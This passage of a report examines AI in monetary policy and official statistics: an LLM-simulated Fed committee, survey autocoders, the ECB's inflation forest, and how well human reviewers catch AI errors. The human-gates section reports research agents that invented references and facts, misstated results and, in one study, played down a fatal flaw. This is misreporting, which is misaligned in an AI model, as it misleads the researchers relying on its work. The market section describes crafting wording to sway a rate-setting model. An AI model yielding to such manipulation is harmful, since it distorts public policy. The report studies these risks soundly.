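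GPT-4o could recall the outcome of 97.2% of the meetings when asked directly, which raises the problem of look-ahead bias. However, the simulation's average error was similar for meetings before the model's training data ended (8.2 basis points) and the 22 meetings afterwards (9.1). Nine of the ten largest errors came at meetings whose outcome the model could recall. The simulation got the direction right at only 78% of meetings from 2023 onwards, but it did about as badly in 2015–2019, so the lack of remembered outcomes may not be why.

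Forecasts of future meetings provide a cleaner test. The first pointed to a cut in April 2026 and the second to a rise in June, but the Fed held rates both times. Kazinnik and Sinclair then corrected the program and recorded a forecast of 3.58% for July. The Fed kept its range, whose midpoint is 3.625%. Three meetings are far too few to judge how well the method works.

A low error means only that the simulation matched the Fed's decisions, which may have been wrong. In January 2022, with US inflation above 7%, the Fed kept its rate near zero, and the simulation's rate was about 0.3 points higher. This is one of the larger errors in the study, although many economists think the Fed began raising rates too late. When the Fed raised rates by three quarters of a point at several meetings later that year, the simulated increases were about half a point. The Taylor rule's poor score likewise shows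 how often the Fed departed from the rule, not that following the rule would have led to worse policy.

### Copilots, agents and an AI rate-setter

The BIS's *Artificial intelligence and human capital* (2025) contrasts two ways AI might change central banks. "AI copilots" make staff more productive without fundamentally changing how they work, and banks already use them. The ECB's machine-learning inflation model, which informs rate decisions without making them, is close to a copilot. "AI agents" automate particular tasks and can replace people in certain roles. The BIS expects agents could transform central banks' work within a decade, but says human oversight will remain essential. Kihara, reporting for Reuters, notes that few central banks may be ready to let agents set monetary policy.

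Some writers outside central banks want AI to run the Fed. *The Bots Are Coming for the Federal Reserve* (Fitzgerald, 2026) argues for this and welcomes a November *New York Times* essay that does the same, by Sebastian Mallaby, a biographer of former Fed chair Alan Greenspan. Blockworks' *SimFOMC*, from a cryptocurrency newsletter, argues that a model able to predict what people will do in their jobs can do those jobs for them, and concludes that Kazinnik and Sinclair's system is ready to replace the Fed.

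That inference fails because the simulation began each meeting from the real committee's last decision, so a mistake at one meeting could not carry over to the next. An AI system in charge of rates would start each meeting from its own last decision, including any mistake in it.

A better argument starts from time inconsistency. Friedman's and Taylor's rules are simple partly because people had to write them down and calculate the results. A trained model could respond to hundreds of indicators, and a central bank could freeze it before the events it would respond to. The bank would then have the commitment of a rule and some of the flexibility of a committee. Staff could also test the model on thousands of invented crises before using it, which they cannot do with a new governor.

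A central bank's promise changes what firms and unions expect only if they can tell what the bank has promised. Anyone can calculate the interest rate a Taylor rule prescribes, but a language model's behaviour is harder to predict even with its settings frozen, and the same model can give different answers to the same question.

Giving the model a smaller role would avoid some of these problems. A central bank could publish the model's recommended rate before each meeting and explain any departure from it, as the Cato Institute wants for simple rules. Policymakers would keep every vote, and the public would see when their decision differed from the recommendation. Giving the model one vote in twelve would rarely change the outcome, but legislators would have to decide who is accountable for that vote.

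A routine market operation would be easier to delegate. In the first half of 2026 the Fed bought about $160 billion of Treasury bills to keep enough reserves in the banking system. An AI agent could choose the timing and size of such purchases within limits set by the committee, and staff could see fairly quickly whether banks were short of reserves.

### Who sets the objective and who may override it

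Any system that sets interest rates needs a value for how much unemployment is worth accepting to reduce inflation. In the time-inconsistency example, the 4 in the loss formula sets this trade-off. Data cannot determine the right number, because it depends on whose losses matter most. US politicians disagree even about whether employment should be a goal. According to the House Financial Services Committee's *Chairman Hill Reintroduces Bill to Focus Federal Reserve Solely on Curbing Inflation*, Representative French Hill wants the Fed to pursue price stability alone.

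Writing the goal into law might not be enough to control a language model. When Kazinnik and Sinclair told their simulated committee to care only about inflation during the 2021–2022 surge, its rate rose by only about 6 basis points per meeting. Replacing four of its twelve members had a much larger effect. In a scenario with rising unemployment and stubborn inflation, a committee with four new "hawks", who worry most about inflation, ended the year with rates 1.68 percentage points higher than one with four new "doves", who worry more about jobs.

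The two results are not directly comparable because the second built up over four meetings, but even at the first meeting the added hawks favoured a rate 0.37 points higher than the added doves did. Friedman was therefore half right about appointments, at least in this simulation, where changing the chair made almost no difference but changing a third of the members made a large one. With an AI committee, that influence would pass to whoever writes the descriptions of its members, a technical job that legislators do not normally scrutinise.

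Officials would also need a way to stop the system in an emergency. In March 2020, when the Fed cut rates by a full point as the pandemic spread, the simulation left rates about two thirds of a point too high by the Fed's standard. But if officials can override the system whenever they like, firms and unions will expect them to, and officials will again be tempted to allow surprise inflation. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, Friedman saw the same problem in putting his own rule into law and giving the Fed's board members an interest in following it.

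A legislature could make the model's decisions harder to override, for example by requiring a large majority of the committee and a public explanation. It would have to apply the same conditions to changes in the model, because a model that is never updated gradually becomes outdated, and officials who can choose its replacement can choose one that favours lower rates.

### When markets learn to anticipate the system

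Supporters of rules value predictability because people can plan better if they know how the central bank will react. With a Taylor rule, people need to follow only inflation and output, which are hard for a private firm to manipulate. A language model that reads news and speeches is easier to influence.

Kazinnik and Sinclair's experiment suggests that an AI committee would not automatically be safe from political pressure. They simulated the July 2026 meeting with a president demanding a cut of one percentage point. When only the chair knew of the demand and gave in to it, the other members voted the proposal down and the rate barely moved. When every member knew, the rate fell by about 10 basis points, although the message contained no economic information. A public demand for a rise pushed the rate up by a similar amount. Traders with a copy of the model could also search for wording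 that shifts its decisions and place their bets before spreading the text. Keeping the model secret would make this harder, but it would also stop the public from checking the model.

Another problem is that the simulated members' rate recommendations depend partly on market expectations. If investors expect a cut because they think the model will cut, and the model cuts because investors expect it, the rate may have little to do with the economy. Human committees can have the same problem, but their members can decide that the market has misread them and say so.

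The Fed warns that its comparisons with simple rules leave out how the economy would have developed differently if the Fed had followed those rules. The warning also applies to AI. A model trained on past data reflects how firms and investors behaved when people set interest rates, and firms and investors may behave differently once they know that a model sets them.

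## Whether AI codes and forecasts better than staff

Each view of how to divide the work between people and software depends partly on which makes fewer mistakes. A statistics office can test this for coding within weeks by asking experts to code the same answers. A central bank has to wait for the outcome of each forecast, and it sees few outcomes in a year. The evidence is therefore much stronger for coding than for forecasting.

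### When coders disagree

Coding is hard even for experts. *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* (Barragán, Pérez-Bote and colleagues, 2025) reports that Spain's classification of economic activities has 664 categories at its most detailed level, some with blurred boundaries, and that many of the descriptions people give are vague or incomplete. In the US, someone who writes "firefighter/paramedic" fits two occupations, so two trained coders may well choose different ones.

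The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had to deal with disagreements between human coders when it tested an autocoder on reports of workplace injuries. It collects about 300,000 of these reports a year and gives each one six codes, covering the worker's occupation and details of the injury. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) describes how the bureau established the right answers. The bureau drew 1,000 cases from 2011 at random, hid the original codes and sent each case to three experts in different regions, who coded it without conferring. Experts in the national office then settled the disagreements, which produced what statisticians call a gold standard.

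On average, any two of the regional experts agreed on only 70.4% of cases, so many of the "correct" codes were rulings on cases that competent people read differently. *Evaluating a respondent-led look-up tool for occupation coding* reports much higher agreement, with trained office coders giving the same detailed occupation code 95.1% of the time. But coders who follow the same manual can make the same mistake, so high agreement does not prove that the codes are right.

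Measure compared the gold standard with the codes that the bureau's manual process had produced in 2011. That process included automated checks and reviews by state and national staff. The autocoder was a neural network trained on 1.2 million other cases from 2011 to 2015.

| Code | Manual process, % correct | Neural network, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3 | 78.6 |
| Nature of injury | 80.4 | 91.1 |
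| Part of body | 84.4 | 91.9 |
| Event | 52.4 | 69.8 |
| Source of injury | 62.8 | 75.8 |
| Secondary source | 79.4 | 85.0 |

The network made an estimated 39% fewer errors than the manual process, even though it learned from codes that staff had assigned or reviewed. This is possible because coders make different mistakes, and a model trained on many similar descriptions tends to learn the code that most coders chose. If most coders made the same mistake, the network would learn it too.

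The network also did better on a score that weights rare and common codes equally. For occupation, it scored 56.0 out of 100 and the manual process 46.4. That eases the worry that autocoders neglect rare categories, although both scores are low. When Measure counted only the first two digits of the occupation code, the network was right 90.2% of the time and the manual process 83.4%. Many errors were therefore between similar occupations, and would distort detailed tables more than broad ones.

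This is good evidence that an autocoder can beat an ordinary production process, but weaker evidence that it can beat the best human coders, because Measure does not report how often each regional expert matched the final gold standard. The test and training cases also came from overlapping years, so the result does not show whether accuracy would hold as the data drift over time. *Transforming Zambia's Labour Force Survey using artificial intelligence* (Rossow, Edison and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that language models could substantially improve accuracy in Zambia, where interviewers usually assign the codes.

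### Confidence thresholds and the cases left to clerks

An office can use both software and clerks to code the same survey. An autocoder gives each possible code a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The office accepts the top code if its score reaches a chosen threshold and sends the other cases to clerks. A higher threshold usually means fewer errors among the accepted codes but more work for the clerks.

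When CodIA, the autocoder at Spain's statistics office, had to give a single code, it was right for 69% of test descriptions. Its developers had removed useless and incomplete descriptions from that test. When they added difficult queries that people had emailed to the office, accuracy fell to 53%. Users can also set a very low threshold, and CodIA then offers a list of about eight codes, which includes the right one around 85% of the time. It could therefore save a clerk a lot of searching, even if it would be a poor replacement for one.

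The US Census Bureau uses a threshold in the American Community Survey, which produces more than two million job and industry descriptions to code each year. Until 2012, clerks reviewed every case. The bureau then introduced an autocoder that matched phrases to a dictionary built from past answers. Gerard reports that it handled about 30% of cases and clerks coded the rest.

In late 2025 the bureau switched to an autocoder built on Llama, an open language model from Meta. The autocoder predicts industry and occupation together, so the word "hospital" in an employer's name makes it more likely to predict a healthcare occupation. It can output only codes on the bureau's lists.

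Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues (2026) report in *From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models* that the new autocoder can assign an industry in 70% of cases, up from 54%, and an occupation in 68%, up from 43%. It can assign both in 52% of cases, up from 28%. This last figure matters most for the workload, because the old system sent a case to a clerk for both codes if either score was too low. About 500,000 fewer cases a year now go to manual coding, a fall of roughly a third.

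The bureau's contractors found that a threshold of 0.82 gave an error rate of about 6%, which is the most the bureau allows its clerks. This doesn't show that the autocoder is as good as a clerk, because it keeps only the cases with the highest confidence scores, which are probably easier than average. Suppose that half of all cases are easy and half are hard, and that clerks get 2% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones wrong, for an overall error rate of 6%. An autocoder that gets 6% of the easy cases wrong would make three times as many errors on them as the clerks would.

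Beckhusen and colleagues also do not explain how they decided which codes were errors. The autocoder learned from codes that clerks assigned in 2024. If clerks' codes also served as the right answers in the test, the 6% measures how often the autocoder disagreed with clerks, including any cases in which the autocoder was right. The saving in clerical work is well established, but showing that the autocoder is more accurate than clerks would require a gold standard like the one at the BLS.

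The financial savings are less certain. The new autocoder takes about six hours to run, while the old one took 20 minutes. Clerks also now receive a harder mix of cases, and Beckhusen and colleagues ask whether more referrals could cancel out the savings. They also note that simple matching rules handle some answers better than a language model.

The BLS has gone further in automating its injury survey. According to the BLS, software assigned 26% of occupation codes in 2014, about 85% of all codes in 2019 and about 92% for 2021 and 2022. In 2020, staff hand-coded every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" because such cases were new and common. This was a sensible precaution, since a model can give a wrong code a high confidence score when a case is unlike its training data.

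In some business surveys, the Census Bureau asks respondents to choose from codes that software suggests. Wiley (2026), in *2022: A Machine Learning Odyssey*, reports that this cut manual classification by 58% for industries and 78% for products. These figures measure work saved rather than accuracy, and respondents do not always choose well. In the study of the occupation look-up tool, people's choices matched office coding only 64.7% of the time.

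### Trials in the UK and Australia

The ONS had an autocoder before it tried language models. According to the ONS Data Science Campus's *Automated coding of Standard Industrial and Occupational Classifications (SIC/SOC)*, the tool coded about 65% of occupations and 55% of industries, and expert coders handled the rest. The tool's managers reported that it was over 90% accurate.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) tested ClassifAI on thousands of answers from October 2023 to March 2024. ClassifAI searches the industry classification for entries similar in meaning to the answer, and a language model then picks the best one. ONS Data Science Campus' *ClassifAI* reports a "marginal improvement" over an older machine-learning method but gives no error rate. Because the test treated clerks' codes as correct, it could show which program agreed with clerks more often, but not whether either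 program was better than a clerk.

A survey respondent who gives their industry as "school" has not provided enough information for even the best coder to assign an exact code. Survey Assist, which builds on ClassifAI, uses a language model to ask a follow-up question while the person is still completing the survey. *SOCbot* (2026) describes a similar tool that matched the reliability of trained coders.

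The ONS has not published an error rate for Survey Assist. In its October 2025 record, *Survey Assist*, the ONS says it is testing the tool against answers that clerks have coded. If the tests succeed, clerks will not review the tool's codes in live use. Instead, the ONS will regularly run it on a fixed set of gold-standard cases. For a fair test, the expert coders would also need to see the answers to the tool's follow-up questions. Otherwise, the ONS could count a code as wrong because the tool had information that the expert lacked.

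Results from live use of Survey Assist are still some time away, because the ONS designed it for the new Transformed Labour Force Survey, which was not ready to replace the current survey in July 2026. McKeown and Lambert (2026), in *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey*, expect the replacement in 2027. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Progress against 2025 recommendations* lists the accuracy of self-reported industries and occupations among the remaining problems.

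When the ABS revised its occupation classification, it used ChatGPT to draft lists of the tasks in each occupation, not to code survey answers. The Canberra Times' *Government getting high-quality results from AI* (2024), an opinion piece on the Australian Treasury ministers' website, gives a precision and recall of about 69%, which means that roughly three in ten drafted tasks were wrong and the drafts missed a similar share of the correct ones.

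Even so, analysts could correct the drafts faster than they could write their own, which is how the trial saved about 1,600 hours. In one test, two thirds of the experts failed to tell ChatGPT's descriptions from human ones. This shows the drafts were convincing, but the precision figure is better evidence of their quality. The trial used a model that is now several generations old, so its results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

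The ABS has built an autocoder that uses an older kind of machine learning. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Whole of Australian Government Occupation Coding Service* quotes a Queensland office that coded 100,000 records in five minutes, a job that took its staff weeks, but gives no accuracy figure. The ABS planned to use the service for the 2026 Census.

### How the ECB's inflation model works

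A central bank needs a forecast to show how likely different inflation rates are, because a forecast of 2% calls for more caution if 3% is quite likely than if it is almost impossible. The ECB's machine-learning inflation model, in use since late 2022, is therefore a quantile regression forest, which estimates these probabilities.

Most of the ECB's standard models are linear, meaning that a shock twice as large has twice the effect. Prices do not always behave that way. The ECB gives the example of firms that raise prices much faster after a large shock than after a small one. A forest can learn such patterns without an economist specifying them in advance. It works as follows:

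1. Staff collect data on past periods. For each one they record about 60 indicators, such as wages and financial conditions, and the inflation that followed.
2. The program takes a random selection of these periods and builds a decision tree. It finds the indicator and cut-off that best separate periods of high and low inflation, for instance wage growth above or below 3%. It then splits each group again in the same way until the groups are small.
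3. It builds many more trees, each from a different random selection, so that the forecast does not depend on the quirks of one tree.
4. Staff enter the latest indicators. Each tree leads to one small group of past periods in which conditions were similar.
5. The program gives each past period a weight that depends on how often it appears in those groups. The inflation rates that followed, with their weights, form the forecast.

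Suppose the matching periods had inflation of 2.0%, 2.2%, 2.4%, 2.7% and 3.1%, with weights of 10%, 25%, 30%, 25% and 10%. The middle forecast is 2.4%. The ECB plots a band from the 16th to the 84th percentile, which runs from 2.2% to 2.7% in this example. If the official projection were 2.1%, it would fall below the band, and staff would treat this as a warning that inflation could be higher than projected.

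A standard random forest forecasts by averaging past outcomes, so it cannot predict inflation higher than any in its training data. However, economists can backtest it without look-ahead bias.

*Density forecasts of inflation* (Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes, 2024) found that a quantile regression forest was competitive with advanced linear models and with judgement-based surveys of forecasters. Its median forecasts were very close to the ECB's official ones. Since the ECB's other models are mostly linear, staff judgement had probably allowed for some of the nonlinear patterns that the forest found. On this evidence, the forest roughly matched the staff but did not clearly beat them.

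### The two warnings in 2025

*Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026) compares the forest's forecasts for 2025 with the official projections of core inflation, which excludes energy and food. For the second and fourth quarters, most or all of the forest's band lay above the official projection, and core inflation then came in about 0.2 percentage points above the projection. The projection was more accurate when it was near the middle of the band.

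That is encouraging, but two correct warnings are weak evidence. If official projections were equally likely to be too high or too low, two random warnings would both point in the right direction a quarter of the time. The two quarters were also not fully independent tests, because whatever led staff to underestimate inflation in the spring may have persisted into the autumn. If the forest's warnings were right 70% of the time, it would take about 37 independent warnings to distinguish them reliably from coin tosses, or more than 18 years at two warnings a year.

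The comparison was also an imperfect test of AI against staff. Staff already used the forest to help produce the short-term forecast, so the official projections may have included some of its signals. The ECB also updates the forest several times a quarter but publishes projections only once, so later versions of the forest use newer data than the projections. Lenza and Paredes, two of the economists who wrote the comparison, had helped develop the model.

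The forest may still be worth using even if it is no more accurate than the staff. Warnings that prompt economists to look again at wages are useful if they are right often enough to justify the time spent on them. To judge that, the ECB would need a record of false alarms and missed rises as well as successes.

### Forecasting tournaments

Tournaments produce results faster because they ask many questions at once. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares AI systems with professional forecasters on questions about a wide range of events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals outscored a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93.5% of the time.

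The published figures imply that the true gap between the teams could plausibly be about six points in either direction, so the result does not prove that they were equal. Still, the AI team has improved a great deal since the second quarter of 2025, when it trailed by 20 points.

The choice of AI system made a large difference. All 274 systems combined trailed the professionals by about 12 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual system. A central bank that bought a single system could not count on it to perform as well as the top ten systems combined.

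AI did better in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. AI systems came first, second and fifth in the contest that ended in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, describes such wins as closer to exhibition results than strict head-to-head tests. The article also reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on the institute's own questions.

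These results are good evidence that AI can forecast well in general. They are less informative about inflation, because the professionals in the tournaments were not central bank economists, who work on the same few variables for years and sometimes have unpublished data. The closest evidence for economic data is the live test by Zhao and colleagues, in which GPT-5 tied with the consensus of professional economists on US indicators.

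### A fair test for a particular task

*AI and quality in official statistics* (2025) points out that statistics offices have no agreed way to evaluate work by language models. For coding, though, the BLS test needs only a few additions. The office would take a random sample of current answers, including vague ones, and code it three ways: with clerks alone, with the autocoder alone, and with the autocoder passing uncertain cases to clerks. The clerks should work at their normal speed and see the autocoder's suggestions only where the office plans to show them in live use. Experts who had seen none of the results would then set the gold standard and mark cases where more than one code was defensible.

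The office should compare errors in both the published totals and individual records, since an autocoder that is right 97.2% of the time can still overstate the number of people in an occupation. It should also check small occupations separately and record what each method cost. With an error rate of 6%, a sample of 1,000 records gives a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.5 percentage points, and 10,000 records reduce it to about half a point. The larger sample would be expensive to code by hand, but it would settle most practical questions about the current version of the autocoder.

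For forecasts, staff and the model would need the same data and deadline, and staff would have to record their forecast before seeing the model's. They could then make a second forecast with the model's help, which would show whether it improves their work even if it does not beat them. Each forecast should include probability bands, so that the bank can check whether outcomes fall inside the 68% band about 68% of the time. The ECB could collect results faster by running the test for each euro area country and for separate groups of prices. But a shock such as a jump in energy prices would affect many of those forecasts at once, so 20 countries would provide much less evidence than 20 independent tests.

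## Whether human review catches AI errors

When an autocoder passes uncertain cases to clerks, the accuracy of the final figures depends on whether the wrong codes reach a clerk and whether the clerk notices them. Offices often know how many records their staff review, but there is less evidence on how many errors they find, and it is less reassuring.

### How many errors review can remove

Suppose an autocoder gets 3% of a million records wrong, which makes 30,000 errors. It sends the 10% of records with the lowest confidence scores to staff, and these contain 60% of the errors. If reviewers never replace a correct code with a wrong one, then

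remaining error rate = 3% × (1 − share of errors sent to staff × share of those that staff catch).

| Reviewers | Errors corrected | Errors left | Remaining error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch 80% of the errors they see | 14,400 | 15,600 | 1.56% |
| Defer to the software and catch 40% | 7,200 | 22,800 | 2.28% |
| Catch every error they see | 18,000 | 12,000 | 1.2% |

Even perfect reviewers would leave 1.2% of records wrong, because 12,000 errors are among the 900,000 records that nobody checks. If better confidence scores helped the office send 80% of all errors to reviewers, and the reviewers caught 80% of those, only 1.08% of records would still be wrong. An office may therefore gain more from improving how it selects records for review than from urging its staff to be careful.

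The assumption that reviewers add no errors is optimistic. The 100,000 records they see include 82,000 correct codes, and wrongly changing 5% of those would add 4,100 errors. The reviewers who catch only 40% of errors would add more than they fixed if they wrongly changed more than about 9% of the correct codes. That could happen with vague job descriptions, since trained coders often disagree on them.

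### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Automation bias is one reason reviewers miss errors. It is closely related to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A clerk who is shown a suggested code for "engineer" may check only whether it is plausible, rather than decide which occupation fits best as they would when coding from scratch. When the description is vague, the suggested code is usually plausible.

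Survey statisticians knew this problem before they used AI. In dependent verification, a second coder sees the first coder's answer and decides whether to change it. In independent verification, the second coder works without seeing that answer, and the office then compares the two codes. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework from survey coding in which dependent verification misses errors because people save effort, rely on mental shortcuts, trust sources they like and expect a system's output to follow some logic.

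Rare errors are harder to notice. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading job titles is a different task, but staff who check accepted codes may also miss more errors than those who check the review queue, because errors are rarer there. In the example, 1.3% of the accepted records are wrong, compared with 18% of those in the queue.

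Reviewers may also lack time. Reviewing 100,000 records at a minute each takes about 1,670 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. At ten seconds each, it takes about seven weeks, but that leaves a clerk little time to do anything except agree. Ben Green, a University of Michigan professor who studies government algorithms, made a similar point that people who check automated decisions to close email accounts have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

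More time would not help a reviewer who lacks the necessary information. An economist who checks an AI-written summary for a rate-setting committee can tell whether its sentences make sense, but would have to read the original documents to notice that it omits a risk.

Finally, people who rarely do a task unaided may get worse at it. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. When working without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else may have contributed to the fall. In a statistics office, an autocoder also handles the easy cases on which new clerks would have learned the classification.

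### Trials with machine-suggested answers

Beck and colleagues tested some of these explanations with 2,784 US adults recruited online. Each participant checked ten suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The correct values were known, so the researchers could count the errors participants missed (undercorrection) and the correct figures they changed (overcorrection).

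Some participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and this extra work made them more likely to accept wrong ones. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. An office creates the same incentive to accept suggestions if a clerk can accept a code with one click but has to search a long classification to change it.

Participants' attitudes to AI, measured a week earlier, predicted performance better than age or other demographic traits. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall. But the researchers did not assign these attitudes at random, so making staff more sceptical might not make them better reviewers.

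Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied a task closer to survey coding. They hired 410 online workers to label excerpts from recorded conversations. The main experiment used 200 excerpts about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York, and a partial repeat used 200 from conversations in Boston. Five people labelled each excerpt, either unaided or with labels suggested by a language model.

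A majority of the five chose about 40% of the labels GPT-4 proposed for the New York excerpts when they could not see its suggestions. When they could, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%. Seeing the suggestions did not speed up their work, but most groups that saw them felt more confident in their answers.

The suggestions also changed the totals. Without them, the workers found four of the 200 New York excerpts in which someone based a vaccination decision on data, and with them they found 19. A statistics office publishing such counts would have reported a figure nearly five times as high because its workers saw the suggestions. The themes were open to interpretation, so some of the extra labels may have been reasonable. Trained coders with firmer rules might also resist suggestions better.

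Showing people a model's suggested labels can also inflate its score if their labels are then used to test it. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 0.47 out of 1 against labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. The higher score did not reflect a better model, so experts who set the gold standard for testing an autocoder should not see its answers.

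Trials with trained survey coders are scarce. *Submission of Materials for the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* (Kaplan, 2021) describes a relevant trial that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics planned for its survey of workplace injuries. Participants would code 24 invented cases, some with codes suggested by software and some without. The bureau would vary whether it described the software as highly accurate or still prone to mistakes, whether it showed how likely each suggested code was to be right, and whether suggestions appeared before or after the participant's first choice.

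The plan used online workers because the bureau had few coders and a bad first experience might have permanently discouraged those coders from using the tool. The plan reports no results, but any office could run the timing comparison with its own staff.

### When people resist bad advice

People do not always defer to software. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, describes three experiments in the Netherlands. The first two had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction, which the researchers attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, and then made simulated decisions about teachers' contracts.

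In all three experiments, people followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. That is evidence against a special trust in machines, but people could still trust both too much. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

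*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy items, the study's statistical model predicted that 8.3% of cadets would follow it, compared with 18.2% of the public. The comparison adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and experience with AI, but cadets differ from the public in other ways too. It suggests that results from online volunteers may overstate how often selected and trained staff defer to AI, but it does not show which part of their selection or training helps.

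The broadest evidence comes from Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better.

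For coding, this is a reason not to have staff review every record. The neural network that the Bureau of Labor Statistics tested made fewer errors than the manual process, so reviewers who could change any of its codes might well have lowered its accuracy. Sending staff only the uncertain cases is more promising, because a clerk may be better than the software on those even if the software is better overall. An office would have to test this on the cases in the queue, since average accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on them.

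### Green's argument against oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021, revised 2022) surveys 41 such policies. Green found that most people cannot do what the policies ask of them, so the policies can make a faulty system seem acceptable. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who checks each case, and the public stops asking whether the agency should have adopted the software. The official may then take the blame for the software's errors, much as in Elish's crumple zone.

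Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one for a particular decision and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it.

One reply is that Green's evidence shows that some oversight works badly, not that all oversight must fail. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) groups the factors that affect whether oversight is effective into the system's technical design, the person overseeing it and that person's working conditions. The experiments support this approach. For example, the effort needed to reject a suggestion, which an office can change, affected how many errors people accepted.

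*The Human Oversight Fallacy* shares Green's doubts about human judgement but still considers oversight a necessary safeguard. Removing a weak check does not improve the software. In the example, even the deferential reviewers correct 7,200 errors, which reduces the total as long as they add fewer of their own.

The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* proposes testing human overseers. It begins with the 2018 death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car in the US. The car had driven itself for almost 20 minutes and alerted its human operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. The operator's presence met a formal requirement for oversight, but a test could have shown that a person in that position could not react in time.

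Defenders of oversight who reply this way concede much of Green's case, since he also wants evidence that oversight works. They still disagree with him about what to do without that evidence. Green would not let the agency use the algorithm, while a defender might accept an untested reviewer as better than none. An office has little excuse for not testing its reviewers of survey coding, because it can do so in a few weeks. Green's objection is harder to answer for AI-written briefings, because reviewers have no agreed list of what a good summary must include.

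Green's point about legitimacy applies to statistics too. An office might assure the public that "staff review uncertain cases". In the example, that statement would be true, but staff would never see 40% of the errors.

### Human gates in AI-assisted research

Reviewers can also approve the plan for an analysis instead of checking its finished output. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested this in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* with AI agents that carried out whole social science studies, from research question to draft paper. This task is closer to analytical work at a central bank than to coding.

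In one arm, the agents wrote their own code to prepare and analyse the data, and moved from stage to stage without human approval. In the other, fixed programs did the data work and a researcher had to approve decisions at three gates. The researcher chose the question at the first gate, judged the identification strategy (how a study separates cause from coincidence) at the second, and decided whether to publish at the third. The first two gates came before the final estimates, so nobody could approve a method because they liked its result.

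Both arms used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each produced 100 studies, spread evenly over four datasets. Three experts judged every study. At least one critical failure occurred in 72% of the studies without gates and fixed programs, compared with 16% of those with them.

| Main failure | Without gates and fixed programs | With both |
|---|---|---|
| Invented references or facts | 21 | 3 |
| Text that did not match the results | 18 | 3 |
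| Question the data could not answer | 17 | 4 |
| Unsound identification strategy | 15 | 5 |
| Data-processing error | 1 | 1 |

The 16% failure rate counts a study that the researcher refused to publish as a success. That is reasonable if the goal is to keep bad studies from readers, but the other arm had no way to refuse. The experts found the identification strategy unsound in 35% of studies with gates, so at least 19 of the 100 had that fault without counting as failures. The share with an unsound strategy was 69% in the other arm, so the improvement on this measure was still large but much smaller than in the headline figures.

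The headline comparison also does not isolate the gates' contribution, because the fixed programs changed at the same time. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran 80 more studies, 20 in each group, to separate the two effects.

| Failure rate | With human gates | Without human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written data code | 45% | 70% |

Thirteen of 40 studies failed with gates, compared with 21 of 40 without. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine, so the evidence for the gates is only suggestive. Gates cut the failure rate by 15 percentage points with fixed programs and by 25 points without them. Fixed programs had a larger effect, cutting the rate by 25 points with gates and by 35 points without.

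The full arrangement helped most with population registers from Qing-dynasty China, where failures fell from 88% to 16%. Failures fell least, from 64% to 20%, on a modern Chinese survey of older adults. Zhu and colleagues expected checks to matter most for data that the model knew least about, and the registers hardly appear in the published medical literature. The follow-up experiment did not include the registers, so it is unclear whether the people or the fixed programs reduced the failures there.

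In one study, the agents proposed to measure how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation, using city residents as the comparison group. A fixed test showed that the two groups were already on different trends before the scheme began. The AI played this down in early drafts but treated it as more serious in later rounds of review, and the researcher finally refused to publish. The researcher did not have to discover the fault because a program had already reported it.

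The experiment did not record how long researchers spent at each gate or whether others would have decided differently, so it is better evidence for a way of organising the work than for how well people review. A statistical office could use the same order, with a statistician approving the method and its tests before anyone sees the new unemployment rate.

### Matching review to the theme

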